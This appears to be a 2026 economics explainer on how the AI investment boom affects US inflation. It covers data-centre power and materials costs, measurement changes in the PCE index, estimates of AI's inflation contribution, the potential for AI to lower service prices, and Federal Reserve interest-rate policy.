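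The cost of generating power is harder to contain. When data centres use up a region's spare capacity, grid operators have to turn to more expensive power stations, which raises the wholesale price for everyone. A new gas-fired station typically takes several years to build, and a long transmission line can take ten.

Household electricity makes up roughly 1.2 per cent of the PCE index. A 6.8 per cent annual rise in its price adds about 0.08 percentage points to total inflation. If the price had risen only as fast as other prices, it would have added 0.04 points. Even if data centres caused the entire difference, their direct effect on inflation through household bills would be about 0.04 points.

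Goldman Sachs puts the effect of data centres' power demand at 0.05 to 0.10 points, according to 金十数据's *AI投资热潮正给通胀加压* (2026), a Chinese summary of a MarketWatch report. This figure is higher, probably because it includes businesses' power bills. Core inflation excludes household electricity but includes the electricity costs that businesses such as hospitals and restaurants pass on to customers. Abecasis and Wei found that medical care, restaurants and transport passed on the most.

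### Building materials and equipment

Businesses do most AI investment, so its effect is easiest to see in the prices producers charge, as O'Trakoun (2026) of the Richmond Fed pointed out in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*. These prices have risen sharply for circuit boards and computer storage since late 2025. Some members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee noted large increases for steel as well as chips in July (*Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*, 2026).

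Goldman estimated that higher industrial metal prices had added about 0.05 percentage points to core inflation. Households buy metals mainly in products such as cars and appliances, where metals make up only a small part of the price. Higher metal prices also make new homes more expensive, but the PCE index counts rents instead of house prices, so this effect can take years to show up.

How long a shortage lasts depends on the product. Steel mills with idle furnaces can raise output within months. A new copper mine can take more than a decade to open, and buyers of the largest electrical transformers often wait two to four years. Data centre materials that are also used in offices and factories should be easier to get, since spending on those buildings has fallen.

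Several committee members reported notable pay rises for electricians, machinists and engineers in sectors connected to the buildout. Goldman found no sign of a wider effect on construction workers' pay in the states with the most data-centre building, which is consistent with shortages in only a few trades.

### The change in measurement

On 30 September 2026, BEA changed how it measures three prices in the PCE index, including that of software. The Federal Reserve's staff estimated that the change lowered measured inflation for August from 3.8 to 3.6 per cent, and core inflation from 3.4 to 3.2 per cent. If the difference was the same in October, that month's core rate of 3.3 per cent would have been about 3.5 per cent under the old method. BEA also revised earlier data, which helps explain how October's rate could be a three-year high when the published rate for May had been 3.4 per cent.

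For software, BEA now combines the CPI series with producer prices for video games and for hosting websites and other online services, according to its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). This reduces but does not eliminate the influence of flash drives. BEA also replaced the price series for legal services, because the old one had become erratic and no longer met the standards for publication. It did not announce a change for laptops or other electronics.

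The third change was to portfolio management. Suppose an investor pays an adviser 1 per cent a year to manage $100,000 of shares. If the shares rise by 20 per cent, the annual fee rises from $1,000 to $1,200. Under the old method, this counted as a 20 per cent price increase, even though the adviser still charged 1 per cent. BEA now estimates the quantity of advice from employment data for the industry and treats the rest of the growth in spending as a price change.

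This change lowered the yearly price increase for portfolio management from 22 to about 13 per cent, according to an estimate in FXStreet (2026). If the service makes up 1.5 per cent of the core index, the change lowers core inflation by a little over 0.1 percentage points, more than half of the total revision. The AI boom therefore still raises measured inflation by lifting share prices, an effect not included in Goldman's list of AI-related prices.

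The change did not lower the prices households pay, and its timing attracted suspicion. President Trump had dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics less than a year earlier and was demanding lower interest rates. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) nevertheless called the changes "entirely defensible on technical grounds", and the problems with flash drives and advisers' fees support that view.

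### How much AI, tariffs and energy each added

Estimates of AI's total effect on inflation range from 0.1 to 0.45 percentage points:

| Estimate | Measure of inflation | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | Core CPI | 0.1 points |
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | Core PCE | 0.3 points |
| CIBC, using data to May 2026 | Total PCE | 0.3 points |
| Minneapolis Fed, August 2026 | Core PCE | 0.4 points |
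| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Core PCE | 0.45 points |

CIBC, a Canadian bank, compared how much computers, software and electricity were adding to inflation with how much they had added in the past, and attributed the whole difference to AI. This probably overstates AI's effect, because tariffs and fuel costs also raised some of those prices. CIBC called the method "an admittedly rough guide".

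Goldman's October estimate consists of about 0.20 points from software and accessories, 0.15 from electronics, 0.05 to 0.10 from electricity and 0.05 from metals. The bank considers most of the software part a measurement problem. Without software, AI's contribution would be about 0.25 points, which is closer to the extra cost households face from the buildout, though some software really has become more expensive.

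The Minneapolis Fed study estimated that tariffs had added 0.2 to 0.4 points. Their effect is hard to separate completely from that of AI, because many electronics are imports. Suppose a $1,000 laptop faces a 10 per cent tariff and its memory becomes $150 more expensive. The tariff alone would add $100 and the memory alone would add $150. Together they add $265, because the importer also pays the tariff on the extra $150, and there is no correct way to divide that additional $15 between tariffs and AI.

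Energy matters most for total inflation. Energy and groceries, which core inflation leaves out, make up roughly 12 per cent of the PCE index. Prices in the other 88 per cent rose by 3.3 per cent, which contributed 2.9 points to October's total inflation of 3.8 per cent. Energy and groceries contributed the remaining 0.9 points. If their prices had risen by 2 per cent, they would have contributed about 0.25 points.

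These figures give a rough breakdown of why total inflation was 1.8 points above the Federal Reserve's target in October:

| Cause | Contribution to the 1.8 points above target |
|---|---|
| Energy and groceries, directly | about 0.65 |
| AI (Goldman's 0.45 points of core inflation) | about 0.4 |
| Tariffs | 0.2–0.35 |
| Everything else | 0.4–0.55 |

The breakdown is approximate because the estimates come from different months and researchers, who did not design them to add up. "Everything else" includes energy costs that businesses have passed on, such as diesel for deliveries, as well as services whose prices were already rising quickly. It could also include a general effect of the AI boom on demand. By these figures, total inflation without AI would have been about 3.4 per cent, still far above the target.

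Total inflation reached 4.1 per cent in May 2026, fell in June as energy prices dropped, and rose again when fighting between the United States and Iran pushed energy prices back up. The effect of tariffs was fading. By September, Federal Reserve officials increasingly thought that the AI buildout was doing more than tariffs to keep goods prices rising, according to 东方财富网's *美联储官员：AI投资激增加剧了美国通胀压力* (2026), a Chinese report on the Washington Post's coverage of the September minutes.

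Goldman expects AI's contribution to inflation to peak at about 0.5 points at the end of 2026 and drop to 0.1 by the end of 2027. That contribution can fall even if electronics prices don't. For example, if the MacBook stays at $1,999, it will stop adding to yearly inflation in June 2027, a year after its $300 price increase.

An earlier Goldman forecast is a reason to be cautious about this one. In February 2026 Goldman expected core inflation to fall to 2.2 per cent by the end of the year as the effect of tariffs faded, according to Wallstreetcn's *The turning point of inflation in the United States has arrived!* (2026). But it was 3.3 per cent in October, after energy and AI had put new pressure on prices. AI's contribution will fall as quickly as Goldman expects only if data-centre spending stops growing faster than the supply of chips and power.

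### Whether the effect has spread

Federal Reserve policymakers disagree about how widely AI has raised prices. At the July meeting, several thought the effect on consumer prices was still limited to certain categories. Several others thought AI investment was already raising prices more broadly, or soon would, by increasing aggregate demand. A few said it was too early to tell.

By late October, many Fed officials saw AI demand straining supply and raising the prices of technology-related consumer goods, and several said the pressure was spreading "beyond industries directly affected by data center construction", as Lichtenberg reported from the minutes. Earlier that month, Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee had worried that data-centre costs were spreading and that inflation was starting to look like the result of an overheating economy. Almazora (2026) wrote in *Fed officials flag AI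 boom as inflation driver before October vote* that officials increasingly treated the boom as a lasting source of inflation.

It isn't clear that more policymakers had come to believe in a broad effect, because that group is "several" policymakers in both months' minutes, which give no exact numbers. The October comment could also describe something other than excess demand. If a hospital raises its charges because electricity and computers cost more, price pressure has spread to another industry, but the economy as a whole may not be overheating.

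Several policymakers had already observed in July that prices were rising across many kinds of goods and services. Some added that inflation seemed high even without the items that tariffs and energy affected most. These observations are consistent with AI raising prices broadly, but they don't show that it did.

Goldman's estimate adds up the effects on a few chosen products and their costs, so it leaves out any price increases that come from the wealth effect. A low estimate from this method is therefore weak evidence that the buildout has raised the prices of only a few goods.

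Pay is a better test, since pay growth normally speeds up when an economy overheats. Instead, yearly growth in hourly pay slowed from 3.5 per cent in June to 3.1 per cent in August, according to Federal Reserve staff, and Rainey reported 3.0 per cent for November. The slowdown suggests that AI has so far raised prices mainly by making particular products scarce. It may also have raised demand across the economy, but probably only slightly.

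## Why cheaper office work may not lower the cost of living

AI can make office work much cheaper without noticeably lowering the cost of living, because households spend most of their money on other things. Lichtenberg reported in April 2026 that investors such as Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla expect AI to hold down inflation for years. AI will probably lower the prices of some services, but under plausible assumptions this would reduce inflation by less than half a percentage point a year, even if firms passed on all their savings.

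### The most that customers could save

Suppose 15 per cent of household spending goes on services such as insurance, banking and legal advice. Labour exposed to AI makes up 40 per cent of the cost of these services, and AI cuts the cost of that labour by 30 per cent over five years. The effect on the price level is

fall in price level = s × e × c × p

where s is the services' share of household spending, e is exposed labour's share of their cost, c is the cut in the cost of that labour, and p is pass-through. If customers receive the whole saving, the result is

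15% × 40% × 30% × 100% = 1.8%

or about 0.36 percentage points a year. A household that spends $6,000 a month would be saving $108 a month by the fifth year. If inflation would otherwise have been 2 per cent, it would be about 1.6 per cent, so prices would still rise.

This counts only the services that households buy directly. AI can also cut costs in a supermarket's head office or a hospital's billing department. The table shows what happens if exposed labour also makes up 10 per cent of the cost of everything else, and what happens under other assumptions:

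| Assumptions | Fall in price level over five years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1.8% | 0.36 points |
| Customers get half the saving | 0.9% | 0.18 points |
| AI cuts exposed labour costs by 60% | 3.6% | 0.72 points |
| AI does all the exposed work for free | 6.0% | 1.2 points |
| 30% cut, including exposed labour in everything else | 4.4% | 0.87 points |
| 60% cut, including exposed labour in everything else | 8.7% | 1.7 points |

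Even in the last row, prices would not fall if inflation would otherwise be 2 per cent. For prices to fall on these wider assumptions, AI would have to cut exposed labour costs by about 70 per cent in five years, and firms would have to pass on all the savings. If inflation would otherwise stay at October's 3.8 per cent, prices would keep rising even if AI did all the exposed work for free.

If the 4.4 per cent saving arrived in two years instead of five, it would lower annual inflation by 2.2 points, which could cause slight deflation for those two years. Inflation would return to 2 per cent once firms had made the savings, unless AI kept cutting costs.

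The example also leaves out the cost of AI. The company in Citrini's memo cut its spending on employees by 30 per cent, or $30 million, but spent $15 million more on AI. If that is typical, spending on AI offsets half of the saving on labour, and the fall in prices in the first example shrinks from 1.8 to 0.9 per cent.

### How much of the saving firms keep

A firm without competitors keeps part of any saving. Suppose a software company sells 100 − P subscriptions when it charges P dollars, and each subscription costs it $40 to provide. Its most profitable price is (100 + 40) ÷ 2, or $70. If AI cuts the cost to $20, that price falls to $60, so customers get half of the $20 saving. If several rivals had the same costs and competed hard, the price would fall by close to $20. State Street, an asset manager, expects AI to lower inflation only as its productivity gains spread and competition strengthens.

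A law firm can use AI to work faster without charging clients less if its hourly rates rise. Associates (lawyers below partner level) at the largest US firms charged an average of $798 an hour in 2026, up 33 per cent since 2023, according to HCAMag's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*. A ten-hour job cost about $6,000 in 2023. At the new rate, AI would have to cut the hours by a quarter to keep the bill the same. If it cut them by 30 per cent, the client would pay about $5,590, or 7 per cent less.

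Goldman Sachs has asked law firms how much time AI saves them and expects a share of the savings. Morgan Stanley plans to put most of its outside legal work up for competitive bidding by the end of 2026. But Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citigroup, said that firms had not yet made a general move away from hourly billing.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Efficiency Gains Push Accounting Firms to Reimagine Pricing* reported a 2025 survey in which accountants' median hourly rate had risen by nearly 7 per cent in two years, to $170. Some firms now base fees on what the work is worth to the client instead of how long it takes. If an accountant charges $1,000 for advice that saves a client $5,000 in tax, preparing it in half the time with AI gives the accountant no reason to charge less.

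Consulting offers better evidence that clients can get some of the savings. The accounting and consulting firm PwC cut some prices after clients asked for their "fair share" of its AI efficiencies, but Carrier Management (2025) reported that these cuts had levelled off because AI was also improving the work. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reported that the Italian bank UniCredit had reduced its spending on consultants by 24 per cent in the first half of the year, and the French bank Société Générale by 9 per cent. The banks may have bought less advice, so these figures do not measure prices. Worldwide spending on technology consultants was still on course to rise by 8 per cent in 2026, to $420 billion.

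Most of these clients are businesses, so households benefit only if the clients pass on the savings. If a law firm passes 60 per cent of its cost savings on to a bank, and the bank passes half of that on to its household customers, they receive 30 per cent of the law firm's savings.

Firms seem more willing to pass on higher costs than savings. The Richmond Fed (2026) reported that firms affected by expensive oil had passed on only part of the increase, but would pass on about 90 per cent if oil prices rose further and stayed high. These survey answers are about oil, so they don't show what firms will do with savings from AI. In the December 2025 edition of the same survey, finance chiefs did not expect AI to produce measurable cost savings in 2026 (Richmond Fed, 2025).

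AI could also weaken price competition. 杨 and 安 (2026) warn in the Chinese commentary *人工智能技术红利未至，通胀冲击先行* that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between firms. If one shop's algorithm matches every price cut within seconds, its rival gains no customers by cutting prices and soon stops doing so.

The finance professor Jeremy Siegel expects buyers to use AI too. He wrote that personal AI agents that compare offers and negotiate contracts could become "an important competitive, and disinflationary, force" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*). Many people overpay for insurance or broadband because switching takes an afternoon, and an agent could switch for them every year. This would lower prices even where AI had not reduced the supplier's costs. Both effects are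 plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how large either is across the whole economy.

### Baumol's cost disease

Productivity gains in one industry can raise prices in another because employers compete for the same workers. The economist William Baumol explained this effect, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in 1967.

Suppose accountants and nursery staff both earn $30 an hour. AI lets each accountant do twice as much work, so accounting firms hire more people and raise pay to $36. Young people choosing a career now prefer accounting, so nurseries have to pay about $36 too. Each nursery worker still looks after the same number of children, so the labour cost of an hour of childcare rises by 20 per cent. The labour cost of a tax return that used to take an hour falls by 40 per cent, from $30 to $18. A family that used to spend four times as much on childcare as on accounting now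 pays 8 per cent more in total.

The family is not worse off if its own pay has also risen by 20 per cent. Childcare now costs more relative to accounting, but an hour's work buys as much childcare as before and more accounting.

The disease also means that each further saving on office work lowers the cost of living by less. In the first example, AI cuts the price of exposed services by 12 per cent. If households buy the same amount as before, these services fall from 15 to about 13.4 per cent of spending. A second 12 per cent cut would then lower the price level by 1.6 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for the first.

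Baumol's mechanism depends on workers having better offers elsewhere. If AI puts accountants out of work, some will apply for nursery jobs, and nurseries can fill vacancies without raising pay. Mass job loss would therefore weaken the cost disease, which is a problem of full employment. US pay is growing by only 3.0 per cent and firms are hiring little, so AI is probably not yet driving up wages in other services this way. But health care, education and construction are already taking on more workers, according to PIMCO, and employers in these sectors could have to raise pay to attract staff if hiring picks up.

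AI could also weaken the cost disease by taking over some of the work where productivity grows slowly. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, Baumol's effect shrinks machines' share of the economy as they become more productive, but automation spreads to new tasks fast enough to outweigh it. AI can already do the paperwork that takes up much of a doctor's day, but robots that can safely look after small children are much further away.

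### Housing, land and energy

Housing accounts for roughly a sixth of the PCE index and a third of the CPI. Most of the cost of a home is land, materials and building work, and AI does little to reduce these costs for now. Suppose a new home costs $400,000, including $20,000 for design, legal work and permits. If AI halves that $20,000, the home costs 2.5 per cent less.

Land is especially hard to make cheaper because nobody can produce more of it in a city centre. If AI raises incomes, people can bid more for the same homes, and landlords receive part of the gain. In the first example, rents rising just 2 percentage points or so a year faster would cancel the 0.36-point saving in the PCE index. Looser planning rules could prevent some of that rise by letting developers build more homes on the same land.

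Energy will also take time to become plentiful, since power stations and transmission lines are slow to build. AI could eventually speed up the design of batteries or reactors, but somebody would still have to build them.

### Cheaper AI and greater use of it

The price of AI is falling very fast by some measures. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games fell thirteenfold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of reaching 75 per cent fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

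Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. He used 21,024 list prices and a measure of each model's ability to estimate that the price of a token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) fell by about 40 per cent a year at constant quality. His index did not fall between January and July 2026. His data also do not establish that the cost of completing a task fell, but they are a weak test because he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from mid-2026, and applied it to earlier months.

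The two results differ partly because Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest model that was good enough, while Zhu tracked the whole market. A firm that sorts emails can switch to the cheapest adequate model, but a firm that always buys the best model may see its bill rise.

As AI gets cheaper, further price cuts save customers less on office work. If a person charges $100 to review a contract and AI does it for $1, the customer could save $99. If AI's price then falls to 10 cents, the customer saves only another 90 cents.

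Customers may also use much more AI as prices fall. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient use of coal would increase total coal consumption, because people would find new uses for cheaper steam power. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies this argument to AI, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap model made bulk document processing and constant code generation affordable.

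When the price of AI falls, total spending on it rises only if use grows enough to outweigh the price cut. If tokens become 40 per cent cheaper, a firm's bill stays the same when it uses 67 per cent more of them. Coding agents, which write and test software on their own, went from using 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). To keep the cost of a request the same, the price per token would have had to fall by 65 per cent.

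Lower prices may not have caused most of that increase. The same study could not establish how strongly token use responded to price, and developers also give harder work to more capable agents. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) estimated that a 10 per cent cut in a task's cost increased its use by only about 3 per cent, so spending would fall by about 7 per cent. This estimate is preliminary and compares existing tasks, so it misses new uses that become affordable. *State of AI* (2026) also found that demand responded weakly to price overall, although use of some very cheap models rose sharply.

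Using more AI can improve office work without lowering its price. A lawyer might have AI check a contract 20 times instead of once and give the client a safer contract for the same fee. The extra computing also adds to demand for chips and electricity.

### Evidence that AI is already lowering prices

The most direct evidence comes from *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026). It groups 61 US industries by how much their firms reported using AI, and compares price growth in 2022 and 2023 with earlier trends. Prices rose by about 2.3 per cent a year in the industries that used AI most and 5.6 per cent in the others. After accounting for earlier differences, the gap was about 2 percentage points a year. Labour's share of costs also fell more in the industries that used AI most.

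If AI caused this gap, and these industries made up 15 per cent of household spending, AI would already have been lowering inflation by 0.3 percentage points a year, close to the 0.36 points in the first example. But ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so most of the period came before firms used generative AI widely. Expensive energy and shortages of parts were also raising prices in other industries. Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the gap.

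Their result is compatible with Abo-Zaid's finding that prices grew faster in AI-exposed industries, because they measured reported use of AI instead of exposure to it. More generally, the St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) found that producer prices grew more slowly in industries with unusually strong productivity growth than in other industries. This supports the view that competition eventually makes firms pass savings on to buyers.

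Productivity may already be holding down US inflation for reasons other than AI. Kitco's *Boston Fed paper says strong productivity blunted tariff inflation impact* (2026) reports that the paper concluded strong productivity had softened the effect of tariffs on prices. But Carollo and colleagues attributed the recent pickup in productivity mainly to factors that predated the spread of generative AI. In June, Axios quoted Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed as saying companies "haven't seen the productivity yet".

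Official price indexes miss some savings. If someone who used to pay $200 for a tax return now prepares it with a chatbot they already use, their cost of living falls, but the index may not change because it tracks what tax preparers charge. Statisticians also miss quality gains when they compare each AI model's price only with its own earlier price. Zhu calculated that this method showed prices falling 7 per cent a year instead of 40. If AI services made up 0.5 per cent of household spending, the error would overstate annual inflation by about 0.2 percentage points.

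This may be the best argument that AI is lowering the cost of living more than the data show. Households that spend most of their income on rent, food and fuel benefit the least.

### Why a central bank would offset a general fall in prices

New technology has lowered the general price level before. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab pointed to the Great Deflation of the 1870s, which followed the Industrial Revolution, in Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation* (2026). But the United States had no central bank at the time to keep prices from falling when output grew faster than the supply of gold, to which the dollar was tied from 1879.

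The Federal Reserve aims to keep inflation at 2 per cent. If AI pushed inflation below that target, the Fed would cut interest rates to raise spending until inflation recovered. It would do so partly because falling prices make debts harder to repay. A shop with a $5,000 monthly loan payment still owes $5,000 after its prices and revenue fall by 10 per cent.

Suppose a household earns $2,000 a month and spends $400 on office services and $1,600 on childcare. AI then halves the labour needed for office services. For simplicity, wages are the only cost and everyone's pay rises at the same rate:

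| | Pay stays the same | Central bank keeps average prices steady |
|---|---|---|
| Household's pay | $2,000 | $2,222 |
| Office services | $200 | $222 |
| Childcare | $1,600 | $1,778 |
| Total bill | $1,800 | $2,000 |
| Money left over | $200 | $222 |

In both cases the household can buy 11 per cent more than before. In the first, the price level falls by 10 per cent. In the second, the same productivity gain raises pay instead, and childcare costs more, as in Baumol's example.

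The past century of American growth looks like the second case. Output per hour has risen nearly fourfold since 1960, according to PIMCO, yet consumer prices have risen more than tenfold. People became richer because their incomes grew faster than prices.

A central bank can also respond to productivity gains by allowing faster growth. In 1996, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan believed that information technology had increased what the economy could produce. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) describes how his view helped persuade the Fed to keep interest rates steady despite calls to raise them.

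In late 2026 the Fed would welcome lower prices from AI and have no reason to offset them, because inflation is well above its 2 per cent target. A saving of 0.36 percentage points would have reduced October's rate from 3.8 to about 3.4 per cent. But once inflation reached 2 per cent, the Fed would try to stop it falling further. Deflation could still follow if AI reduced costs so quickly that even an interest rate of zero did not raise spending enough to prevent it.

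## Interest rates, real wages and who pays

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September 2026, although its new chair, Kevin Warsh, had argued that AI would help bring inflation down. Higher rates do little to slow data-centre spending, so they mainly hurt people and firms that borrow for other things. The average hour's pay buys about 0.7 per cent less than a year ago, even though unemployment is only 4.0 per cent.

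### Warsh's argument and the September rise

Before he became Fed chair in May 2026, Warsh argued that AI could do a lot to lower inflation (Schmedders, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*, 2026). He reasoned that AI raises productivity, so the economy can supply more at lower cost, inflation falls and the Fed has less need for high interest rates (Kenan Institute, *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy*, 2026).

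In his August speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) left open whether and when AI would cause a lasting rise in productivity, and whether it would complement workers or compete with them. He had set up a task force on productivity and jobs, but said its advice would have "no bearing on decisions we make in the current policy conjuncture".

Instead he set a test for current policy. The Fed had more work to do unless it was confident that underlying inflation was moving to 2 per cent "clearly and at sufficient speed". Prices had risen by more than 3 per cent over the year for 54 per cent of the goods and services in the PCE index, compared with 32 per cent in the two decades before the pandemic.

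On 16 September the Fed's rate-setting committee voted unanimously to raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75 and 4 per cent. It was the first increase since 2023 (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). President Trump had threatened to cut off many trade ties unless rates came down. In a press statement published by the Federal Reserve, Warsh said that productivity growth was strong but inflation had been too high for too long.

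His two positions are compatible, because AI could lower inflation in a few years even if the Fed needs higher rates now. But by his earlier argument, the Fed has little reason to cut rates until the productivity gains outweigh the extra spending.

The committee left its rate unchanged in October. By mid-November, futures prices implied a quarter-point rise at the 8–9 December meeting, another in January and at least one more before the end of 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Christopher Waller says Fed needs January signal or half-point hike* (2026).

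### What other officials think

Most Fed officials who have spoken about AI expect it to raise productivity eventually, but think it is adding to inflation now. Vice chair Philip Jefferson said in November that AI investment was increasing demand and inflation pressure, and that the timing and size of the productivity gains were uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). Governor Lisa Cook said AI-related demand was one reason the risk of higher inflation was growing, *Fed Governor Says AI Investment Pushes Up Prices* reported. Governor Michael Barr had already warned in February that the boom could raise inflation at first and would not justify lower rates, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed's Barr signals patience on rates, warns AI boom could be inflationary* (2026).

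Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed argues that a productivity boom can overheat the economy if people see it coming, much as the BIS model implies. The Kenan Institute notes that people did not expect the internet boom of the mid-1990s, whereas most people now expect AI to bring a boom.

Fed Governor Christopher Waller changed his mind about interest rates as new data came in. In October 2025 he hoped AI would raise living standards without triggering inflation, according to Bloomberg's *Fed's Waller Says No Doubt AI Will Boost GDP, National Income* (2025). In early September 2026 he was inclined to leave rates unchanged, because three-month annualised core inflation had fallen from 4.76 per cent in February to 3.05 per cent in July (Waller, *The Economic Outlook and Some Comments on My Policy Communication*, 2026).

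By November Waller was considering a half-point rise in interest rates. He had said that the Fed should consider one if core consumer prices rose by 0.3 per cent in a month, and they rose by that much in October, according to EconoTimes' *Waller Backs Quarter-Point December Hike as Core CPI Meets Half-Point Threshold* (2026). If prices rose by 0.3 per cent every month, they would rise by 3.7 per cent in a year, but because the monthly figure is rounded, the annual pace could be anywhere from 3.0 to 4.3 per cent. On 18 November he said that the Fed might need to "shock people", and that businesses were getting used to inflation of 3 per cent.

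Waller was not alone, as two policymakers had raised the possibility of a half-point increase at the October meeting, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Consider Bigger December Rate Hike* (2026). The committee had been much more divided in June. Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* reported that many members expected rates to end the year at or slightly below their then-current level, while many others expected them to be higher.

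Some technology executives are more optimistic, and described major productivity gains from AI at a conference Warsh attended in San Francisco on 16 November (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). Their companies may well have made such gains, but the Fed sets rates for the whole economy. Staff at the St. Louis Fed put the probability that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth at only 25 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

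### The precedent of the late 1990s

Optimists often point to the late 1990s, when Greenspan's faith in information technology helped persuade the Fed not to raise rates. Inflation stayed low and unemployment fell.

Greenspan's Fed did not cut rates to make room for the boom. Musalem of the St. Louis Fed pointed out that it kept its rate above 5 per cent while core consumer price inflation fell from about 3 per cent towards 2. That left the inflation-adjusted rate above 3 per cent. The Fed cut rates in 1998 to contain a financial crisis that had spread from Asia to Russia and Brazil, but began raising them again less than a year later because the economy was overheating.

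After inflation, the Fed's interest rate is much lower today than the 3 per cent of the late 1990s. The middle of the Fed's range is about 3.9 per cent, and core consumer prices rose 2.4 per cent in the year to August, so the inflation-adjusted rate is about 1.5 per cent. If inflation is measured by October's core PCE figure of 3.3 per cent, the adjusted rate is only 0.6 per cent. To match the late 1990s, the Fed would have to set its rate at 5.4 per cent on the first measure or 6.3 per cent on the second.

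Other conditions were also more favourable then:

| | Late 1990s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity boom | Came as a surprise | Widely expected, so spending comes early |
| Labour supply | Growing, helped by immigration | Barely growing or shrinking |
| Trade | Expanding, with cheaper imports | Higher tariffs and a trade war with Canada |
| Public finances | Deficits shrinking, then surpluses | Large deficits |
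| Energy | Recession in Asia lowered commodity prices | War with Iran has raised energy prices |

An economy can grow by adding workers as well as by raising productivity. US output per hour has grown by 2.85 per cent a year since the start of 2023, according to *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026). If the labour force also grew by 1 per cent a year, the economy could expand by almost 4 per cent a year without straining its capacity. With no growth in the labour force, the limit is about 2.9 per cent. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, too fast to sustain at that pace of productivity growth.

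Even the 2.85 per cent may overstate the economy's strength, because total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use workers and machines, has still grown no faster than about its ten-year average.

Public deficits add to spending, so the Fed has to restrain private borrowers more to reach the same inflation rate. Tariffs and expensive energy raise prices directly. In the 1990s fiscal policy, trade and energy prices helped Greenspan keep inflation low, so it is hard to say how much productivity contributed. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, also notes in *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking* that many other influences were at work.

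A Taylor rule, a formula that economists use to judge whether interest rates are too high or too low, shows how much the productivity question is worth. One common version is

interest rate = r* + π + 0.5 × (π − 2) + y

where r* is the natural rate of interest, π is inflation and y is the output gap. With a natural rate of 1 per cent, core inflation of 3.3 per cent and output at its sustainable level, the formula gives 4.95 per cent. Suppose AI has secretly raised sustainable output by 1 per cent, so y is −1. The recommended rate drops to 3.95 per cent, roughly where it is now. But if AI has also raised the natural rate by a point, the recommendation goes back to 4.95.

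On these assumptions, optimism about productivity can justify leaving rates unchanged but not cutting them. The Kenan Institute tried three versions of the rule, including one that responds only to inflation, and all three implied higher rates. Warsh doesn't think any such rule is reliable enough to follow, and the natural rate in this example is only a guess.

### Which spending responds to interest rates

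An interest rate rise reduces spending most when interest makes up a large part of the cost of a purchase. The table shows the monthly cost of four kinds of borrowing when the rate goes from 6 to 7 per cent:

| Borrower | At 6 per cent | At 7 per cent | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home buyer, $400,000 over 30 years | $2,398 | $2,661 | 11% |
| Small firm, $500,000 credit line, interest only | $2,500 | $2,917 | 17% |
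| Car buyer, $40,000 over 5 years | $773 | $792 | 2.4% |
| AI firm, $100 million of servers over 5 years | $1.93 million | $1.98 million | 2.4% |

Servers become outdated quickly, so their owner has to earn back the purchase price within a few years. Most of the monthly cost is loan principal, so interest adds little. If the owner expects the servers to bring in $2.5 million a month after running costs, a one-point rise in interest rates won't stop the purchase. In Marketplace's *The AI boom created an inflation problem. What's the Fed to do?* (2026), former Fed governor Randy Kroszner doubted that a half-point rise would slow AI investment, given the excitement about the technology.

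Car loans become only slightly more expensive too, but a household with little left at the end of the month can keep its old car for another year. Lenders may also reject more applicants when rates are high. A home buyer's monthly payment rises much more, and lenders usually limit the loan based on the buyer's income. For a buyer who can pay at most $2,398 a month, the one-point rise reduces the largest affordable loan from $400,000 to about $360,000.

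Higher interest rates hurt small firms more than large ones because small firms depend on bank loans, whose rates often move with the Fed's. If rates rose by one percentage point, a restaurant that owed $500,000 on its credit line would pay an extra $5,000 a year. A large technology company can fund itself from profits or sell fixed-rate bonds.

Lending data support this account. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan compared large US banks' loans to firms that supply the AI buildout with the same banks' loans to other firms. From the start of 2023, lending for investment grew about 6 per cent more for the AI suppliers, although their interest rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. This shows that the boom was strong enough to outweigh more expensive credit, though the suppliers' borrowing might have grown even faster at lower rates.

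They also built a model in which firms have to train staff and reorganise work before they benefit from a new technology. In the model, a central bank that fights inflation aggressively reduces the rise in inflation by about 0.2 percentage points and barely delays adoption. That would answer the objection that rate rises postpone the productivity gains. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that firms can hardly use the technology without this preparation, so they pay for it even when borrowing is expensive. A firm that could adopt AI gradually might well wait for lower rates.

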